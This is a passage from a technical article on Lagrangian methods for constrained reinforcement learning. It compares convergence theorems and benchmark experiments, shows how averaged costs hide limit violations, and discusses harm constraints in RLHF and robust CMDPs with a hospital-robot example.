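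The fourth power comes from three steps that each magnify the error. The policy depends on the estimated values divided by the damping τ, so an error of $e$ in the values changes the log-probabilities by about $e/\tau$. This changes the measured cost, which in turn shifts the multiplier. Only the quadratic damping, of strength μ, limits that shift, so the multiplier can settle about $e/(\tau\mu)$ away from its correct value. The policy then responds to the multiplier's error in proportion to 1/τ. Since τ and μ are both of order ε, the error in cost is of order $e/\varepsilon^3$, which stays below ε only if $e$ is below ε⁴.

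Earlier theorems needed far better approximations. The last column sets all constants to 1.

| Method | Policy updates | Permitted approximation error | For ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, primal-dual | $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ | $\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^6$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Ding and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon^8$ | $10^{-8}$ |
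| Lu, Lin and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon^{16}$ | $10^{-16}$ |

The exponents are only roughly comparable, because the theorems define the error differently. In Ding and colleagues' theorem, for example, the error depends on how well values learned under the current policy carry over to the states that the optimal policy reaches. The newest method instead fits the values on a fixed set of state-action pairs chosen to represent all the features. With 20 features, 210 pairs are enough, although the fit can magnify the approximation error by a factor of about √20.

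Tran and colleagues write the approximation error directly into their guarantee. The final policy's violation is at most of order

$$\varepsilon + \frac{H^{5/3}}{\xi^{1/3}}\,\epsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, ξ is the Slater gap and $\epsilon_{\text{act}}$ measures how much progress the policy loses when it has to fit each update into its limited class. More episodes reduce only the first term. With 10 steps and a gap of 0.5, the second term stays below 0.1 only if $\epsilon_{\text{act}}$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. The policy's features need to capture only differences between actions, which makes a small error easier to achieve. If a low battery makes every action less valuable by the same amount, the policy can ignore it.

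Both theorems require features fixed in advance, whereas a deep network learns its features during training. Tran and colleagues name neural networks as a direction for future work. Designers of deep networks therefore depend on experiments.

### Deep learning on the standard benchmarks

The largest of the recent experiments is in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), which reports 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each. The runs covered eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robots. In four tasks, a small robot moves around a course while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a legged robot runs as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

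They compared the standard update of the Lagrange multiplier with PID, the control method mentioned earlier, and with a fixed multiplier. For the fixed multiplier, they trained at 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and chose the one that best suited the cost limit. They tried two limits on each task, which makes 16 combinations of task and limit. The average cost near the end of training was within the limit in 12 combinations with the standard update, nine with PID and nine with the chosen fixed value.

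The fixed multipliers missed the cost limit in both directions. The average cost was 4.75 on one navigation task, where the limit was 25, and 506 on one running task, where the limit was 400. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to the smoothing they applied when choosing the multiplier. Costs also varied widely between runs with the same multiplier, so a value that worked in one run might not work in another.

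PID did better in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), which introduced it to this field and reported the best results up to then on an earlier version of the benchmark. The new comparison does not refute those results, since it used a single PID setting and left out the term for the trend in cost, but it does show that PID can fail without tuning. The standard update needs tuning too. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the manual for the software that Spoor and colleagues used, warns that a high starting multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while a low one can lead to violations.

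The experiments also show a possible sign of a duality gap. With unrestricted policies, each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. But on the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot hops forward, reward rose steeply with cost up to about 25, then more slowly, and then steeply again above 300. The two-turn robot's network produces this kind of dip in the curve, but noise, smoothing or incomplete training could also cause it.

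Newer methods still aim to reduce the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances to the multiplier update and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty that steadies both the multiplier and the policy, but its method took nearly three times as long to train as a standard one.

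Some designers want a separate limit for every state, so they train a second network to produce a multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse. A network that assigns a large multiplier to a hazardous state also tends to raise the multipliers for safe states nearby, which pushes the policy away from those safe states. The paper adds a quadratic penalty, which responds to a violation immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting.

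### What the averages hide

Spoor and colleagues average each reported cost over ten runs and the last 5 per cent of training, or about 87 rounds of updates per run. Each figure is therefore the cost of a mixture of nearly 900 policies. A user who deploys one of them needs to know how much their costs differ.

The published standard deviations partly answer this question. If costs lie between 0 and a limit $d$ and have an average of $m$, their standard deviation can be at most about $\sqrt{m(d-m)}$, so a larger one means that some costs were over the limit. The table shows this check for four averages that met their limits, assuming that each published standard deviation measures the spread across the ten runs.

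| Task and method | Limit | Average cost | Standard deviation | Largest possible if every run met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, standard update | 10 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Button, PID | 25 | 24.9 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, PID | 25 | 16.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, fixed multiplier | 400 | 284 | 428 | 191 |

Across the three methods, 30 averages met their limits, but in 11 of these at least one run must have exceeded the limit. The number may be higher, because a small spread does not rule out a violation. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method with a good average can still produce runs that violate the constraint, and ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

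Learning curves can mislead in the same way. If ten runs of the standard toy algorithm are at different points in their cycles, their average stays near 1/2 and looks stable, although every run is still oscillating. Tran and colleagues therefore plot one run at a time.

Other papers use similar averages. *SB-TRPO* (2025) follows the usual practice of averaging costs over the last 50 training episodes, with five runs per method, though it also reports how often episodes were safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) divides each cost by the limit and counts a method as safe if the average over three runs, with 20 test episodes each, is at most 1. A method whose runs scored 0.2, 0.4 and 2.1 would pass with an average of 0.9, although the third policy has a cost of more than twice the limit.

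Single episodes can have much higher costs than the average. *Saute RL* (2022) reports training costs on a task in which a simulated car has to reach a goal. With PID, the average cost was 13.7, but one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more. The paper's own method, which includes the remaining budget in the state, had an average cost of 0.2 and almost the same task score.

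*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested six policies trained with a standard Lagrangian method, running each separately for 200 episodes. Across all six, 20.8 per cent of episodes had a cost above the limit, and most of those (13.2 per cent of all episodes) had a cost more than four times the limit. These severe violations alone add more than half the limit to the average cost.

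The policies in that test always took the same action in a given state, although they had learned to choose at random. Many evaluations make this change, which produces a different policy. In the toy problem, a policy that acts fast with probability 0.49 is feasible, but if it always takes its likelier action, it never acts fast and earns nothing. If the probability is 0.51, the same change makes it always act fast, and its cost rises from about the budget to twice the budget. Testers should therefore run the policy exactly as the user will.

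*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a better procedure. It selects one saved policy from each of ten training runs, using ten episodes per candidate, then tests each selected policy on 1,000 more episodes. An episode counts as safe only if every state in it meets every constraint. The paper reports the lowest safety rate among the ten policies as well as the average, so readers can see whether one policy is bad even when the average is high.

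### A harm limit for a language model

Developers can use a Lagrange multiplier to limit harmful output from a language model. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is the model's whole response. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Constrained RLHF adds a second learned model that scores harm, and limits the average harm score.

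*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual training loop. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, and the two scoring models rate them for helpfulness and harm. If average harm is above the limit, the multiplier rises, so harm counts more in the next update.

The limit applies to an average over prompts, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones even within a single model. In the original version of the method, the limit is zero and safe responses can score below zero. If 90 of 100 responses score −1 and the other ten score 8, the average is −0.1 and the model is feasible, although one response in ten is seriously harmful. The limit also does not cover harm that the scoring model fails to recognise.

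RLHF has one advantage over the toy problem. Its objective includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model before this stage of training. If $r$ is the helpfulness score and $c$ the harm score, the best policy at a given multiplier λ is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

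for each prompt $x$ and response $y$. There is only one such policy, so the ties disappear. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this to calculate the multiplier first and then train the language model once. It proves that there is no duality gap if some policy is strictly below the harm limit and the model can represent any policy.

A real network only approximates the formula, and the result can be sensitive to the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with one prompt, two responses and a β of 0.05. The reference model gives the helpful response 30 per cent of the time, which is also the most the limit allows. The correct multiplier is 1. If it is 1 per cent too low, the formula raises the helpful response's share to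 about 34 per cent, above the limit.

In the same example, Li and colleagues found that the standard primal-dual method diverged, while their optimistic version, which predicts the next update as in the optimistic gradients described earlier, converged. The failure depends on the step size. Li and colleagues used a step of 0.6 for the multiplier, but a calculation near the solution shows that the standard method spirals inwards when this step is below about 0.24, if both updates use the previous values.

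For models that can represent any policy, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. For a network with limited capacity, they prove only that the last policy reaches a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on $p_{\min}$, the smallest probability that any policy in the class gives to any response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and responses 100 pieces long, $p_{\min}$ can be at most $10^{-470}$. The theorem therefore does not show that a released model will be close enough to its harm limit to be useful. Even a small neighbourhood would include infeasible models.

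They also trained a language model with seven billion parameters on about 27,000 prompts. The optimistic version met the harm limit and scored higher on helpfulness than the standard method, which became less safe. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the test shows that the new method is more robust but doesn't show that a well-tuned standard method would fail. The same kind of learned scoring models supplied both the training signal and the final grades, so an independent check by people could give a different result.

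Developers can also apply a multiplier without further training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) has a model write several responses and returns the one with the highest value of $r - \lambda c$. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, average harm exceeded the limit when λ was below the calculated value. When λ was above it, the models met the limit but were less helpful than they could have been. One fixed multiplier worked because the candidate responses were random and varied between prompts, so average harm changed gradually with λ. The calculated value puts average harm right at the limit, which leaves no margin for new kinds of prompt.

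### When the environment changes

Suppose 1 per cent of training prompts come from people trying to provoke harmful answers. If the model gives harmful answers to half of these prompts and to 1 per cent of ordinary ones, its overall rate of harmful answers is about 1.5 per cent. If such people send 10 per cent of prompts after release, the rate rises to 5.9 per cent, though the model has not changed.

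The hospital robot faces a similar risk when it leaves the simulator. The optimal policy takes the main hall one time in four, which averages exactly 0.2 collisions per shift if the hall causes 0.5. If the real hall causes 0.6, the same policy averages 0.225. More simulated shifts would not reveal the problem, because the simulator would still use 0.5. Wendl and colleagues' race car stayed within its budget after its fallback policy moved from a simulator to the real track, but on the track it also had SOOPER's monitor and learned from real data.

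A *robust* CMDP deals with this by requiring the policy to stay within budget in every environment $P$ from a set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V_r^P(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} V_c^P(\pi) \le b .$$

If the designers think the hall causes between 0.4 and 0.6 collisions, the robot may take it only one time in five, and its expected reward falls from 7 to 6.8. In this simple case, a safety margin that sets the budget to 0.18 in the simulator leads to the same policy.

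Larger problems are harder because the duality that primal-dual methods rely on can fail, even when the policy is a table. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a robust CMDP can have a duality gap and proposes a method that works on the policy directly, without a multiplier. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that duality can fail because different policies have different worst environments, so their visit frequencies no longer form a convex set.

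Sometimes no single policy can match a mixture's visit frequencies in two different environments. For example, a mixture might give equal weight to two policies. One takes the lift and turns left if it reaches a certain landing, and the other takes the stairs and turns right there. In one environment, the lift always reaches the landing and the stairs do so half the time. To match the mixture, a single policy must turn left on two thirds of its visits to the landing. In a second environment, the lift reaches the landing half the time and the stairs always do, so the single policy must turn left on one third of its visits.

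Fixing the weight on cost does not make the problem easy either, because the environment with the lowest reward may differ from the one with the highest cost. The agent therefore cannot combine reward and cost into one score and work backwards from the last step.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* avoids this drawback by setting a target for reward. For each target, an inner loop searches for the policy whose largest worst-case miss, on either reward or cost, is as small as possible. An outer loop raises the target if the miss is zero and lowers it otherwise. For the hospital robot, a target of 6.8 is achievable. With a target of 7, even the best policy misses both the target and the budget by about 0.02. The method finds a near-optimal policy, but it must repeat the inner search for every target. Nobody has proved that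 a faster version, with one loop and a multiplier, would avoid the duality gap.

The guarantee holds only if the set contains the real environment, and widening the set reduces the reward. If the hall might cause up to one collision per shift, the robot goes back to taking it one time in nine, as it did before it had data on the hall. If the service corridor might also cause more than 0.2 collisions, no mixture of the two routes is feasible throughout the set, and the designers need measurements from the hospital to narrow the set.
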